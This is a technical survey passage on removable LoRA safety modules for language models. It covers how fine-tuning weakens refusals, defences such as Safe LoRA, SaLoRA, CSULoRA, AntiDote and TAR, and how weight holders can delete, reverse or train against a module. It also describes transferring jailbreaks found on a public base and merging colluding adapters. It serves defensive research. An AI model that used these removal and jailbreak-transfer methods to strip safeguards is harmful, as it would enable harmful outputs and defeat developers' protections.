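Suppose a layer receives two numbers for each request, one for how harmful it looks and one for how medical it is. The model refuses if the layer's output is above 1. The frozen weights are (0.5, 0), and the safety module adds (1.5, 0). A harmful medical request, (1, 1), produces an output of 0.5 without the module and 2 with it, so the module makes the model refuse.

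A hospital now trains a task adapter on harmless medical questions. They look like (0.2, 1), because some of them mention poisons and overdoses. They score 0.4, so the model already answers them, but training keeps making the helpful replies more probable and pushes the score down further. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the input, so the task update is a negative multiple of (0.2, 1). If the multiple is −1, the combined weights are

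$$(0.5,\,0) + (1.5,\,0) + (-0.2,\,-1) = (1.8,\,-1)$$

The harmful medical request now scores 0.8, and the model answers it, although the training data contained nothing harmful. A harmful request with no medical content, (1, 0), still scores 1.8 and gets a refusal. A safety test without medical requests would therefore miss the damage.

The task adapter can have the same effect without changing this layer. If it changes an earlier layer so that the harmful request reaches this one as (0.4, 1), the original weights and the intact safety module give a score of 0.8. Small effects also add up. If two task adapters each lower the score from 2 by 0.6, the model still refuses with either one alone, at a score of 1.4, but not with both, at 0.8.

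Fine-tuning does change the activations in real models. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on each layer of Llama-2-7B-chat to separate harmful prompts with safe replies from harmless ones. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the classifiers' accuracy fell by more than 10% at every layer. A classifier retrained on the new activations might do well again, but a safety module with fixed weights, like the original classifiers, has to work with activations that have changed since it was trained.

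They also prove that harmless training can disturb the weights that matter for safety. With W_S for the safety-related part of a weight matrix and G for the gradient of the task update,

$$\lVert W_S\,G^{\top}\rVert_F > \gamma\,\sigma_{\min}$$

where γ measures how strongly harmless prompts activate W_S, and σ_min is the smallest singular value of the loss gradient at the layer's output. The two therefore overlap to some degree. But σ_min can be close to zero, and the result says nothing about the sign of the overlap, so the update might strengthen refusal as easily as weaken it.

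Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak to Protect*, measured the sign. They took a safety direction v from the weights of a LoRA adapter trained for safety, and averaged this score over 1,000 training examples:

$$\text{score} = \frac{g\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here g is the gradient for one example, and a negative average means that training on such examples reduces safety. The average was negative on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for harmful examples and also for GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The calculation used only layers 0 to 15, where the contrast was strongest, so the effect across the whole model may be weaker.

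### Training together, combining later and merging

How much the two adapters interfere depends partly on how the developer combines them:

- If the developer trains the task adapter with the safety module attached, the training loss depends on both. Training can then push directly against the safety module wherever it makes the desired replies less probable. The benefit is that the task adapter learns to do its job with the module in place.
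- If the developer trains the task adapter alone and attaches the safety module later, training has had no module to push against. But neither adapter was fitted to the other, so the task adapter may change the activations that the module reads, and the module may lower task accuracy. SafeGene repairs fine-tuned models this way.
- If the developer merges both at full strength, the model gives the same answers as with both attached, apart from rounding, and the order of merging makes no difference. Averaging them is different because it halves each update. In the example above, the harmful medical request would then score 0.5 + 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.65, lower than with both at full strength.

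Nobody seems to have compared these routes using the same safety module, task and data, so it is unclear how often training with the module attached weakens it in practice.

### Harmless fine-tuning since 2023

Most of the evidence concerns refusals built into a chat model, not those added by a separate module. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. One of the datasets was Alpaca, about 50,000 ordinary instructions with replies. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) repeated that experiment, and *SaLoRA* reported a similar one. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply or, where replies were judged against a list of phrases, the share that got no refusal.

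| Model | Harmless training data | Judge | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Alpaca | Refusal phrases | 3.0 | 86.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Dialogue summaries | Refusal phrases | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dialogue summaries | Refusal phrases | 6.4 | 7.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Alpaca | Llama Guard 3 | 0.0 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Alpaca | Llama Guard 3 | 1.4 | 11.7 |
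| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Alpaca | Llama Guard 3 | 47.8 | 82.5 |

The two Alpaca results for Llama-2, 86.7% and 23.7%, differ greatly, but the teams used different harmful requests, judges and training settings. GPT-4 rated the replies in the 86.7% run at only 2.25 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, so many of them were probably not very harmful.

Newer models often lose less safety during benign fine-tuning. Hsu and colleagues left Llama-3 out of their Alpaca results because its attack success rate (ASR) rose by only about 3% at a sensible learning rate. A higher learning rate weakened safety more, but it also made the model much less useful. *CSULoRA* reports that the harm from benign training varied with the dataset and settings, so its developers mixed in unsafe examples to get a consistent effect. But harmless mathematics training still weakened the refusals of a Llama-3-8B model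 in distillation experiments by Shang and colleagues.

*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger figure, an average ASR of 69.8%, for adapters trained on seven plain pretrained models for eight professional fields, such as medicine and law. Matching adapters whose training data included safety examples averaged 1.4%. Plain pretrained models don't reliably refuse to begin with, so the 69.8% shows how unsafe a model is without safety training, not how much safety the adapters removed.

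### Safe LoRA: projecting the update

Safe LoRA corrects a finished task adapter by comparing it with the change that alignment made to the model. For each layer, Hsu and colleagues compute the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights, usually those of a chat model and its pretrained base:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad \hat{C} = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

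Ĉ is the exact projection onto the directions in V, and C is an approximation that takes about 1/250 of the time to compute. The method replaces the task update ΔW with CΔW in the layers where the two differ most, measured by

$$\frac{\langle \Delta W,\; C\Delta W\rangle_F}{\lVert \Delta W\rVert_F\,\lVert C\Delta W\rVert_F} < \tau$$

The left side is the cosine between the update and its projected version. At τ = 0.35, Safe LoRA projected 7 layers (about 11%) of a Llama-2-7B-chat adapter trained on dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Projection cut ASR from 45.45% to 8.79%, while the summary score fell only from 50.66 to 49.79. For an adapter trained on Alpaca, ASR fell from 86.67% to 6.67%. The method needs both sets of weights but no data or further training.

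Safe LoRA's results are clearer than the explanation for them. If V is a square matrix with an inverse, the exact projection Ĉ is the identity matrix and changes nothing. The approximation C multiplies the update in each direction by the square of V's strength there, divided by V's overall size, so it isn't really a projection. If V has a strength of 0.1 in one direction and an overall size of 2, the multiplier is 0.1²/2 = 0.005, which nearly deletes the update in that direction. Safe LoRA may therefore work partly by shrinking the adapter in a few layers. Consistent with this, when the team trained Llama-2 on harmful examples alone and projected every layer, its ASR returned to 3.03%, the same as before training, and its conversation score was almost unchanged.

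### SaLoRA: keeping new features away from safety features

SaLoRA constrains the task adapter while it trains. The developer runs about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies through the model and records the outputs of each adapted layer. The 32 strongest directions in those outputs form a matrix U, and a fixed module removes them from everything that the task adapter adds:

$$W' = W_{\text{res}} + (I - UU^{\top})BA$$

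W_res is the original matrix adjusted so that the model starts training unchanged. For example, in two dimensions, if the safety direction is (1, 0) and the adapter would add (−3, 2), the module removes the −3 and leaves (0, 2). After training, the developer multiplies the fixed module into B, so the module adds no computation.

The constraint makes training harder. With the usual LoRA starting values, SaLoRA did worse than ordinary LoRA on commonsense questions, so it uses a sample of the task data to choose better ones. With that change, its accuracy at rank 16 was 62.9%, against 59.2% for ordinary LoRA. In the Alpaca test, Llama-2-7B-chat gave unsafe answers 3.5% of the time with SaLoRA and 23.7% with LoRA. Mistral's rate with SaLoRA was 31.7%, lower than the 47.8% before any fine-tuning.

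The harmful test prompts and the prompts used to build the module both came from AdvBench, so the test doesn't show how well SaLoRA handles unfamiliar requests. SaLoRA also requires control of the training run, so it can't be used on an adapter that someone has already published.

Safe LoRA and SaLoRA treat the task update in almost opposite ways. Safe LoRA keeps the part that lies along the alignment directions, while SaLoRA removes the part that lies along the safety directions. Both can be reasonable because Safe LoRA derives its directions from the change in weights and SaLoRA derives them from the model's outputs on harmful prompts. But both also restrict the update, which could reduce the damage regardless of which directions are used. A fair control would shrink or restrict the same adapter by the same amount in random directions.

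### CSULoRA: shrinking instead of cutting

Like Safe LoRA, CSULoRA corrects a finished adapter using the difference V between the chat model and its base. It finds the strongest output and input directions of V, enough to account for 95% of its squared size, and builds the projections P_L and P_R from them. These split the task update into four blocks:

$$P_L\Delta W P_R, \quad P_L\Delta W(I-P_R), \quad (I-P_L)\Delta W P_R, \quad (I-P_L)\Delta W(I-P_R)$$

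The method keeps the block that lies within the alignment directions on both sides. It multiplies each of the other blocks b by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1+E_b/E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{aligned}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}}$$

where E is the squared size of a block. Suppose the aligned block has size 2, the two mixed blocks 1 each and the outside block 6. E_ref is then 2.5, so the mixed blocks keep 71% of their strength and the outside block keeps 29%. The formula never removes a block completely, since the multiplier can't fall below 1/21. A final step converts the result back to the adapter's original rank.

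The developers trained adapters on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples, then compared several corrections. Attack success rate (ASR) is measured on AdvBench by checking responses for refusal phrases, and the other score measures how well the model follows instructions.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, ASR (%) | Llama-3.2-3B, instructions | Gemma-3-4B, ASR (%) | Gemma-3-4B, instructions |
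|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, no adapter | 2.69 | 73.57 | 2.50 | 76.50 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.58 | 82.96 | 48.85 | 84.42 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.12 | 80.89 | 4.04 | 85.06 |
| SaLoRA | 40.58 | 81.59 | 54.62 | 85.00 |
| RESTA | 5.19 | 66.47 | 6.54 | 63.57 |
| CSULoRA | 1.73 | 79.20 | 1.35 | 85.78 |

CSULoRA restored refusals on both models. It kept all of the gain in instruction following on Gemma and more than half of it on Llama. RESTA also restored most refusals, but its instruction scores fell below those of the chat models without an adapter. Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but failed on Llama with the same threshold of 0.5, which supports Li and colleagues' complaint that it depends too much on its settings. SaLoRA was at some disadvantage because it used 64 safety examples instead of about 300.

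CSULoRA needs no training data, but it needs both the pretrained base and the chat model. Its developers warn that the difference between the two includes everything the chat model learned after pretraining, so V is only a rough guide to safety. The comparison also lacks a random-shrinking control.

### Neural weight translation: repairing an adapter without its data

Someone who downloads an adapter usually has neither its training data nor a safety dataset. Arazzi and colleagues train a separate neural network, NeWTral, to convert an unsafe adapter's matrices into safer ones. It learns from pairs of adapters trained on the same professional data, one with safety examples added and one without.

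NeWTral contains two translators. One makes small corrections that preserve most of the adapter's knowledge but leave more harmful answers. The other makes large corrections that usually remove more harm, at a high cost in knowledge. A small routing network looks at simple statistics of each matrix, such as its size and variance, and chooses a mixture:

$$W_{\text{repaired}} = (1-g)\,T_{\text{small}}(W_{\text{unsafe}}) + g\,T_{\text{large}}(W_{\text{unsafe}})$$

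Here W_unsafe is one of the adapter's two matrices, A or B, and g is between 0 and 1. Across seven models, repair cut average ASR from about 70% to 13%. Answers to ordinary professional questions were about 88% similar to the unrepaired adapter's, and their accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

Results were weaker on 14 adapters that other people had published. On more than 1,000 harmful prompts, the share of coherent harmful answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. Twelve adapters improved and two got worse. Across all 14, 207 answers changed from harmful to safe and 61 changed from safe to harmful. Five of the adapters were made for chat models but ran on plain pretrained ones, so their results don't show how repair would work on chat models.

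The repair itself needs no data, but someone must first train a translator for the particular base model, using both professional and safety data. The repair also fails when a publisher designs an adapter to defeat it. After repair, one such adapter answered 85.0% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% for the same adapter without the countermeasure.

Arazzi and colleagues also question whether any fixed safety direction can repair every adapter. They subtracted each unsafe adapter from its safe counterpart and compared the differences across eight fields. The average cosine similarity was 0.028, so the change that made a medical adapter safe was almost unrelated to the one that made a legal adapter safe. This is good evidence against a single universal correction in weight space. It is weaker evidence against CSULoRA, which uses many directions, and the team acknowledges that its measurement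 doesn't rule out that kind of correction.

In the team's own comparison, though, CSULoRA did poorly, lowering the average ASR of professional adapters on chat models only from 54.14% to 43.63%. NeWTral lowered it from 71.39% to 10.46%, but it was tested on pretrained models and had been trained on adapter pairs made for them. CSULoRA's developers had planted unsafe examples in the training data, whereas these adapters were trained only on professional material, so CSULoRA may handle deliberate contamination better than ordinary specialisation. The two studies also used different models and judges, and no experiment has tested these explanations separately.

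### BufferLoRA: a temporary adapter during tuning

BufferLoRA protects a provider that fine-tunes models on data that customers upload. Before training, the provider attaches a frozen adapter that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The customer's adapter trains on top of it, and the provider removes the frozen adapter after training.

The method relies on a model learning little from replies to which it already assigns high probability. For each token, the training signal on its score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. If a safe model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.01, the signal is 0.99. With the temporary adapter attached, the probability might be 0.95 and the signal only 0.05, so training pushes the customer's adapter only weakly toward the harmful behaviour. By the same reasoning, attaching a safety module during training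 on harmful data could be counterproductive, because it increases the signal against refusal.

Gradient measurements by Ham and colleagues support this account. When the model was in its compliant state, the safety scores for both harmful examples and mathematics problems were close to zero. The gradients for mathematics stayed about as large as before and pointed in nearly the same direction, so the model could still learn the task.

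The provider then adds a second adapter, ReinforceLoRA, which it has trained to restore refusals while the temporary adapter is active. To limit interference, it first removes the part of the safety update that writes along the customer adapter's output directions, Q:

$$W_{\text{final}} = W + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Delta W_{\text{user}} + (I-\alpha QQ^{\top})\Delta W_{\text{safety}}\right]$$

Here α sets how much of the overlap the merge removes from the safety update. This protects the customer's task but not the safety module. If refusal depends on the shared directions, the merge weakens refusal.

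Ham and colleagues claim better safety and task performance than earlier defences, with little extra computation. The provider needs control of the training run and, in their setup, 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless queries to build its two adapters. It can then reuse them for every customer without adding safety data to each run. The customer's adapter trains with the temporary adapter attached but runs without it, so it receives somewhat different activations in use than in training, and the effect of this difference remains uncertain.

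### Adapters that are harmless alone but unsafe together

All these methods treat one task adapter at a time. Users often merge several, and *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes a vulnerability that appears only when they do. With any one of the paper's adapters, the model refuses harmful prompts at nearly the normal rate and performs reasonably on ordinary tasks. When a user merges the whole set, the model becomes much more likely to comply with harmful requests, even without special wording in the prompt.

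Testing adapters one at a time is therefore not enough, even if each test is accurate. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical for a public library, since just twenty adapters form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. An operator can test just the combination it plans to deploy, at the strengths it will use, and repeat the test whenever it adds or replaces an adapter.

### What inspection of the weights can detect

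Inspecting an adapter's weights is attractive because it doesn't require running the model. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) tested this approach on 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Some came from ordinary fine-tuning on good replies, and others from DPO with the preferences reversed, so that the model learned to prefer harmful or unhelpful replies. For each layer, Paul measured the size of the update, how its strength was spread across directions, and how closely those directions matched those of an average healthy adapter.

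A simple classifier using these measurements separated healthy adapters from altered ones perfectly (AUC 1.00). However, all the healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and none from DPO, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the training method. A better test compared DPO adapters trained towards harmful replies with DPO adapters trained towards unhelpful ones. The AUC was again 1.00, but the test set had only five adapters.

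The classifier's scores also correlated with harmful compliance across 24 adapters, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Adapters trained towards harmful replies complied with 26.6% of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2% for healthy ones. Those trained towards unhelpful replies also scored as abnormal but complied with only 15.3%, so an adapter with an abnormal score isn't necessarily dangerous.

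The method failed on adapters that Paul built by converting activation directions into LoRA matrices, without gradient training. The classifier trained on DPO adapters rated every one of these as healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00, even though the converted adapters had damaged the model so badly that it could no longer write coherent text. A normal result from such a scan is therefore meaningful only for adapters made with the training methods used to calibrate it.

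An inspector can learn more about an adapter when a trusted reference is available. Arazzi and colleagues measured the cosine between the publisher's change and the correction the translator would have made to the original adapter. It averaged −0.78 for adapters designed to defeat NeWTral, compared with +0.53 for adapters honestly retrained with safety data. That comparison requires the original adapter, which a downloader may not have, and the team didn't build a detector from it. Neither study tested adapters that become unsafe only when combined. An operator could scan the sum of several updates, but Paul calibrated the classifiers on single adapters, so their scores for a sum would be hard to interpret.

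## Removing the module, and who is able to

A detachable safety module leaves the base model unchanged, so anyone who can run the base without the module gets the base model's original answers, including the harmful ones, with no loss of ability. Training the module better doesn't prevent this, because it improves only the part that is removed. The protection therefore depends on who controls the computer that runs the model.

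| Deployment | Who can detach or skip the module | Who can train against it | Who can check that it is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The provider, or an intruder on its servers | The provider | The provider; outsiders only by testing replies |
| Hosted service with customer fine-tuning | The provider, or an intruder on its servers | The provider, and customers through their training data | The provider; outsiders only by testing replies |
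| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the files | Anyone with the files | Each operator, for its own copy |

### A hosted service

A user who sends text to a hosted model can try jailbreaks but can't delete the module's file from the provider's server. The module is more likely to be lost through a mistake. An update may load the wrong version, or the layer names in the module's file may not match those of a new base, so that the software skips some layers. Serving software can keep one base in memory and attach a different adapter for each request. If a request can specify its adapter, the provider has to make sure that no request can select the base alone.

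Simple checks on the server would catch most of these faults. At start-up, the server can compute a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) for the base and the module and compare both with approved values. It can also confirm that every expected layer has a non-zero update. The module could pass these checks and still not affect the replies, since a wrong setting could multiply its output by zero.

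To test that, the provider can send a fixed prompt through the running system and compare the next-token probabilities with stored ones. Suppose the frozen base has a 30% chance of opening its reply to a certain harmful request with a refusal, and the module raises this to 95%. If the running system's chance is 30%, the module isn't working. A gated module needs a test prompt that opens the gate, because on a harmless prompt the system should give the base model's probabilities whether or not the module is there. Logging the module's version and the gate's score with every reply would also let staff find out why a harmful answer got through.

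Outsiders can't see any of this, but they can compare the service's replies statistically with those of a trusted copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) did this and found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave different replies from Meta's published weights. To check for a safety module, an auditor would need a trusted copy with the module attached and would have to include harmful prompts in the test.

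### A service that accepts customer fine-tuning

A customer who uploads training data can't delete the module but can weaken its effect through training. Harmless data may weaken refusals by accident, and a customer can upload harmful examples to weaken them on purpose. The provider can lock the module's parameters during training so that the file's hash doesn't change. But a matching hash doesn't show that the module still works, because the customer's adapter can cancel its effect without changing the file.

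The provider therefore has to test the combination. Before activating a customer's adapter, it can run a fixed set of harmful requests, including some from the customer's field, and compare the attack success rate (ASR) with that of the same system without the adapter. Screening the training data helps but isn't enough, because a filter for harmful content won't stop harmless data that happens to weaken refusals. *Virus* (Huang et al., 2025) also showed that attackers can alter harmful examples to get past such a filter. If the provider lets customers download the finished model, they become weight holders and can do everything described below.

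### Downloadable weights, and why merging doesn't help

Someone who downloads the files can delete the module, set its strength to zero or retrain it. No server-side check applies, because the model runs on that person's own machine. The module is still useful to people who want it, such as a company that downloads a model, attaches a module and offers the result to its own users as a hosted service. Han and Takahashi designed their patch for this situation.

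A publisher could merge the module into the base model and release only the merged weights, which leaves no separate file to delete. If the original base is public, this gives no protection against someone who has the weights, because they can download the original instead. Leaving the base's name off the release would hardly help, since comparing the merged weights with those of well-known models would usually identify the base.

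Merging does help somewhat if the publisher has never released the base, because subtracting the update requires either the module or the original weights. But even a hidden base may not stay hidden if the publisher releases several versions. In *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024), Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen reconstructed a model's original weights from a few LoRA fine-tunes of it. With low-rank updates, the released matrices have the form

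$$W'_1 = W + B_1A_1, \quad W'_2 = W + B_2A_2, \quad \ldots$$

and the method looks for a single W that differs from all of them by a low-rank matrix. If every release contains the same safety module S, the part they share is W + S, and the module stays in place. But if a publisher keeps replacing the module and releases each new merged version, the releases share only W. Frequent safety updates could in this way expose the unprotected base.

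### Compared with safety trained into all the weights

Fine-tuning can also remove safety training that changed every weight, so the fair comparison is how much effort removal takes. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in 2023 that they undid the safety training of Llama 2 chat models with up to 70 billion parameters for less than $200 on one GPU. The SafeGene team needed only 320 harmful examples to make the unsafe copies on which it trained its modules. Some methods need no training. Han and Takahashi cite an experiment by Arditi and colleagues in which directly editing the weights of Qwen chat models gave attack success rates of up to about 80% on HarmBench.

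Not every attempt to remove a model's refusals succeeds. Han and Takahashi tested a public version of Llama-3.2-1B whose maker had tried to do this. It scored only 1.9 points lower than the official chat model on Safety and slightly higher on Cyber. However, the test's system prompt told every model to refuse unsafe requests, so the edit may have a larger effect without that instruction.

Deleting a module is still much easier than removing safety training by fine-tuning. It takes seconds, needs no data or training, and restores the base model's full abilities. Fine-tuning takes some skill, data and computing time, and can make the model worse at other tasks. The extra effort may stop a casual user but is unlikely to stop a determined group. It also matters less once someone publishes a fine-tuned model, because everyone else can download it.

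### Prompts found on a public base

A known base can also help attackers who don't tamper with the module. An attacker can search for jailbreaks on a private copy of the base, with full access to its internals and unlimited tries, then try the successful prompts on a service built from the same base.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how well this works. They fine-tuned each of eight public chat models on five ordinary datasets, such as general instructions, school mathematics and code. The simulated attacker knew which public model each derivative came from but couldn't send the derivative any test queries. The team counted a prompt as transferred if it produced a harmful answer from both the public model and the derivative.

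When GCG, the established attack, was used to find prompts on the public model, 9.4% to 39.6% of them transferred to that model's derivatives, depending on the model. Prompts found on unrelated models transferred less often. The team then developed an attack that searches for prompts likely to survive fine-tuning, and 62.6% to 89.0% of its prompts transferred. On Llama-2-7B, the rate was 69.6%, compared with 47.4% for GCG even when it had direct access to the derivatives' weights. The new attack depends on practice derivatives, which the team fine-tuned in much the same way as the targets. A real company's fine-tuning might differ more.

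The result holds for LoRA derivatives, in which the public weights stay frozen. When the team fine-tuned the eight models on general instructions with LoRA, 66% to 85% of the prompts transferred. For each model, the rate was equal to or up to four percentage points higher than with full fine-tuning. This is plausible because a LoRA derivative still contains every weight the attacker studied.

An added safety module reduced the problem but didn't solve it. The table gives the average share of prompts that transferred to each model's five derivatives with no defence, with circuit breakers (a LoRA safety module), and with a defence that Tan and colleagues propose.

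| Public model | No defence (%) | Circuit breakers (%) | Secretly rewritten base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 69.6 | 54.6 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.8 | 61.6 | 28.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 89.0 | 66.8 | 31.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 67.2 | 52.0 | 23.4 |

The attacker prepared the prompts without seeing the circuit breakers, and more than half still worked. That success rate is a low estimate for an attacker who has the module file.

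The team's own defence is to reorder and rescale the public model's weights in a secret way that leaves its outputs unchanged, then fine-tune the rewritten model. The large improvement is hard to explain. Reordering the neurons shouldn't change what fine-tuning learns, apart from random variation. Rescaling can, because it changes the relative size of the training steps, so it may be why the defence works. If so, the defence would add little protection to a frozen base model, since the rewritten base gives the same answers as the public one. The defence also requires the finished weights to stay private.

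A provider gains some protection by hiding which base model it uses, but it should still expect some jailbreaks found on other models to work on its own. Prompts usually transferred best from the public model that matched the base, though many pairs of different models still had transfer rates above 60%.

### Reversing a published safety direction

Publishing a safety module can also give attackers a tool. Someone with a leaked or stolen copy of the Safety Direction Adapter could apply it in reverse to weaken refusals. Han and Takahashi also warn that people may stack several patches without authorisation. They plan a staged release as a precaution, but acknowledge that no technical measure can rule out these edits once the weights are public.

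How much this precaution helps depends on whether the base is public. For a public chat model, withholding the vector provides little protection, because anyone with a set of harmful and harmless prompts can calculate a similar one, within minutes for a small model. Withholding it mainly stops people who would use a ready-made file but wouldn't make their own. If the base is private, an outsider doesn't have the weights that a reversed patch would modify, but a leaked vector could still help someone who later obtains the weights.

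### TAR and the trouble with testing durability

With the methods covered so far, anyone who holds the weights can remove safety. Tamper resistance aims to make removal by fine-tuning slow or costly. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) introduced an influential method called TAR (tampering attack resistance). During training, TAR repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack and adjusts the weights so that safety survives it. The original paper claimed that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

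Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined TAR and a similar defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or different fine-tuning settings, could remove protection that had looked durable. Anyone who holds the weights can keep changing the settings until an attack works, and a defender can test only a limited number of fine-tuning runs. The paper recommends narrower claims that state exactly which attacks a defence has withstood.

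### AntiDote: training against a simulated tamperer

TAR's simulated attacks are expensive, because each one is a fine-tuning run inside the main training run. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote* (AAAI 2026), replace that run with a second neural network, called a hypernetwork because its output is a set of weights for another network. It reads the model's activations on a harmful prompt and writes a harmful LoRA update H in a single pass. The defender is also a LoRA adapter, D, on a frozen base W. The two take turns:

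1. With the defender fixed, the hypernetwork learns to write updates that make the harmful reply y⁻ more probable than the safe reply y⁺.
2. With the hypernetwork fixed, the defender learns to make the safe reply more probable even with the harmful update attached.

The defender's safety loss is

$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\log\sigma\left[\log p(y^+\mid x;\,W+D+H)-\log p(y^-\mid x;\,W+D+H)\right]$$

If the harmful update makes the harmful reply e² times (about 7.4 times) as probable as the safe one, the difference in brackets is −2 and the loss is 2.13. If the defender reverses those odds, the loss falls to 0.13. Training also includes ordinary tasks, with H removed, and a penalty keeps the defender's predictions on those tasks close to the original model's.

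The team applied this to ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. It then fine-tuned each hardened model on a mixture of 20% harmful and 80% ordinary examples and measured the share of unsafe replies. For comparison, it did the same with several other defences, including TAR and Booster, another method that hardens a model before release.

| Model | No tamper defence (%) | TAR (%) | Booster (%) | AntiDote (%) |
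|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6B | 31.5 | 24.1 | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.7 | 25.8 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 28.5 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4 | 29.8 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.2 | 33.0 | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Average of all ten | 38.6 | 29.0 | 9.6 | 7.4 |

AntiDote cut unsafe replies by about four-fifths on average. It had the lowest rate of unsafe replies on nine of the ten models, and Booster did slightly better on the tenth, Aya. The models trained with AntiDote still learned the ordinary part of the data, with an average accuracy of 92.7% on it, slightly above the 91.6% of models with no tamper defence.

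The hypernetwork's access to the activations seems to be essential. In the extended version of the paper, Sanyal and colleagues gave it only a fixed representation of the prompt, so it couldn't respond to changes in the defender. Llama-3.2-3B trained against this weaker opponent gave unsafe replies 33.1% of the time after harmful fine-tuning, almost as often as with no defence. The simulated tampering has to adapt as the model changes, like the text attacks in ordinary adversarial training.

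Training also has to compute the ordinary-task loss without the harmful update. When the team left the update attached for this loss as well, accuracy fell by about five points on each of the three models tested, while the rate of unsafe replies hardly changed.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the lead over Booster:

- The results for the complete method vary between tables. Gemma-3-27B has an unsafe rate of 9.8% in the main results, and 9.9% and 5.1% in two later comparisons, although its accuracy is 95.3% in all three. AntiDote's average lead over Booster is only 2.3 points, about half of that variation.
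- In a separate test that mixed harmful examples into four benchmark datasets, AntiDote again had the lowest average, 6.3% against Booster's 7.3%. On the school mathematics dataset, though, Booster (6.5%) and another defence, Vaccine (7.9%), both beat AntiDote's 8.8%.
- The BeaverTails project supplied some of the training data, some of the test requests and the classifier that judged the replies. The defence may do worse on other kinds of harm or with another judge.

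The larger concern is that AntiDote's main results cover only one mixture of data, although its stated threat model is an attacker with full access and no limit on method or budget. Such an attacker could use only harmful examples, train for longer or try many settings, which is how Qi, Wei and colleagues found weaknesses in TAR. The hypernetwork also produces a separate update for each prompt, whereas a real attacker trains one update that works on all of them. AntiDote is good evidence that this kind of training makes one plausible attack much less effective, but not that it would stop a determined attacker who has the weights.

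### Could this defence be a detachable module?

During training, AntiDote's defence is already an ordinary LoRA adapter of rank 16 on a frozen base. It becomes part of the model only in the last step, when Sanyal and colleagues merge it:

$$W^{*} = W + D$$

A developer could distribute D as a separate file instead of merging it into W, but anyone with the weights could then delete the file and fine-tune W. Merging prevents this only if W is unavailable. The experiments used public models, so an attacker could avoid the defence by downloading the original. The column for models with no tamper defence gives a rough idea of how that attack would turn out. To benefit from AntiDote, a developer would have to harden a model before its first release and never publish the earlier weights.

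A detachable version makes more sense for a provider that fine-tunes models for its customers. Customers can upload harmful data but can't delete D, so their training has to work against a module designed to resist it. The provider can still replace or remove the module at any time. AntiDote's main test resembles this situation, since it uses data that is one-fifth harmful, which a customer might well upload. A provider could test whether a separate module would resist such training by keeping D attached and frozen, training a customer's adapter on top, and comparing the result with an ordinary refusal module treated the same way.

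### What removability is good for

One advantage of a removable module, for a provider that controls its own servers, is easy rollback. Han and Takahashi's patch made some models worse overall, and a provider that discovers this can detach the patch and recover the earlier model exactly. If safety training had changed all the weights instead, the provider would need to have kept a full copy of the earlier model and would have to redeploy it.

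Removability also makes audits more informative, because an auditor can run the same prompts with the module on and off. Any consistent difference in harmful answers, needless refusals or accuracy must come from the module. Han and Takahashi recommend this paired test. They regard attaching a patch without measuring its effect as a low-assurance option, suitable for less risky uses or as a stopgap before an audit.

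Auditors should read some of the replies as well as count them, because a score can improve without a useful change in behaviour. In one of the pair's examples, the judges labelled a model's reply "accept" before patching and "refusal" afterwards, although both versions opened by explaining that malware authors could do what the user had asked about. In another, the label changed from "refusal" to "accept", but the model still declined to give advice.

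The other main benefit is rapid updates, since the provider can respond to a new jailbreak by replacing only the module. If the new module fails, the system should return to the last version that passed its tests, not to the base model without a module. A careless or malicious employee who can swap modules could also turn off the protection, so the provider should restrict who can make swaps and log every change.
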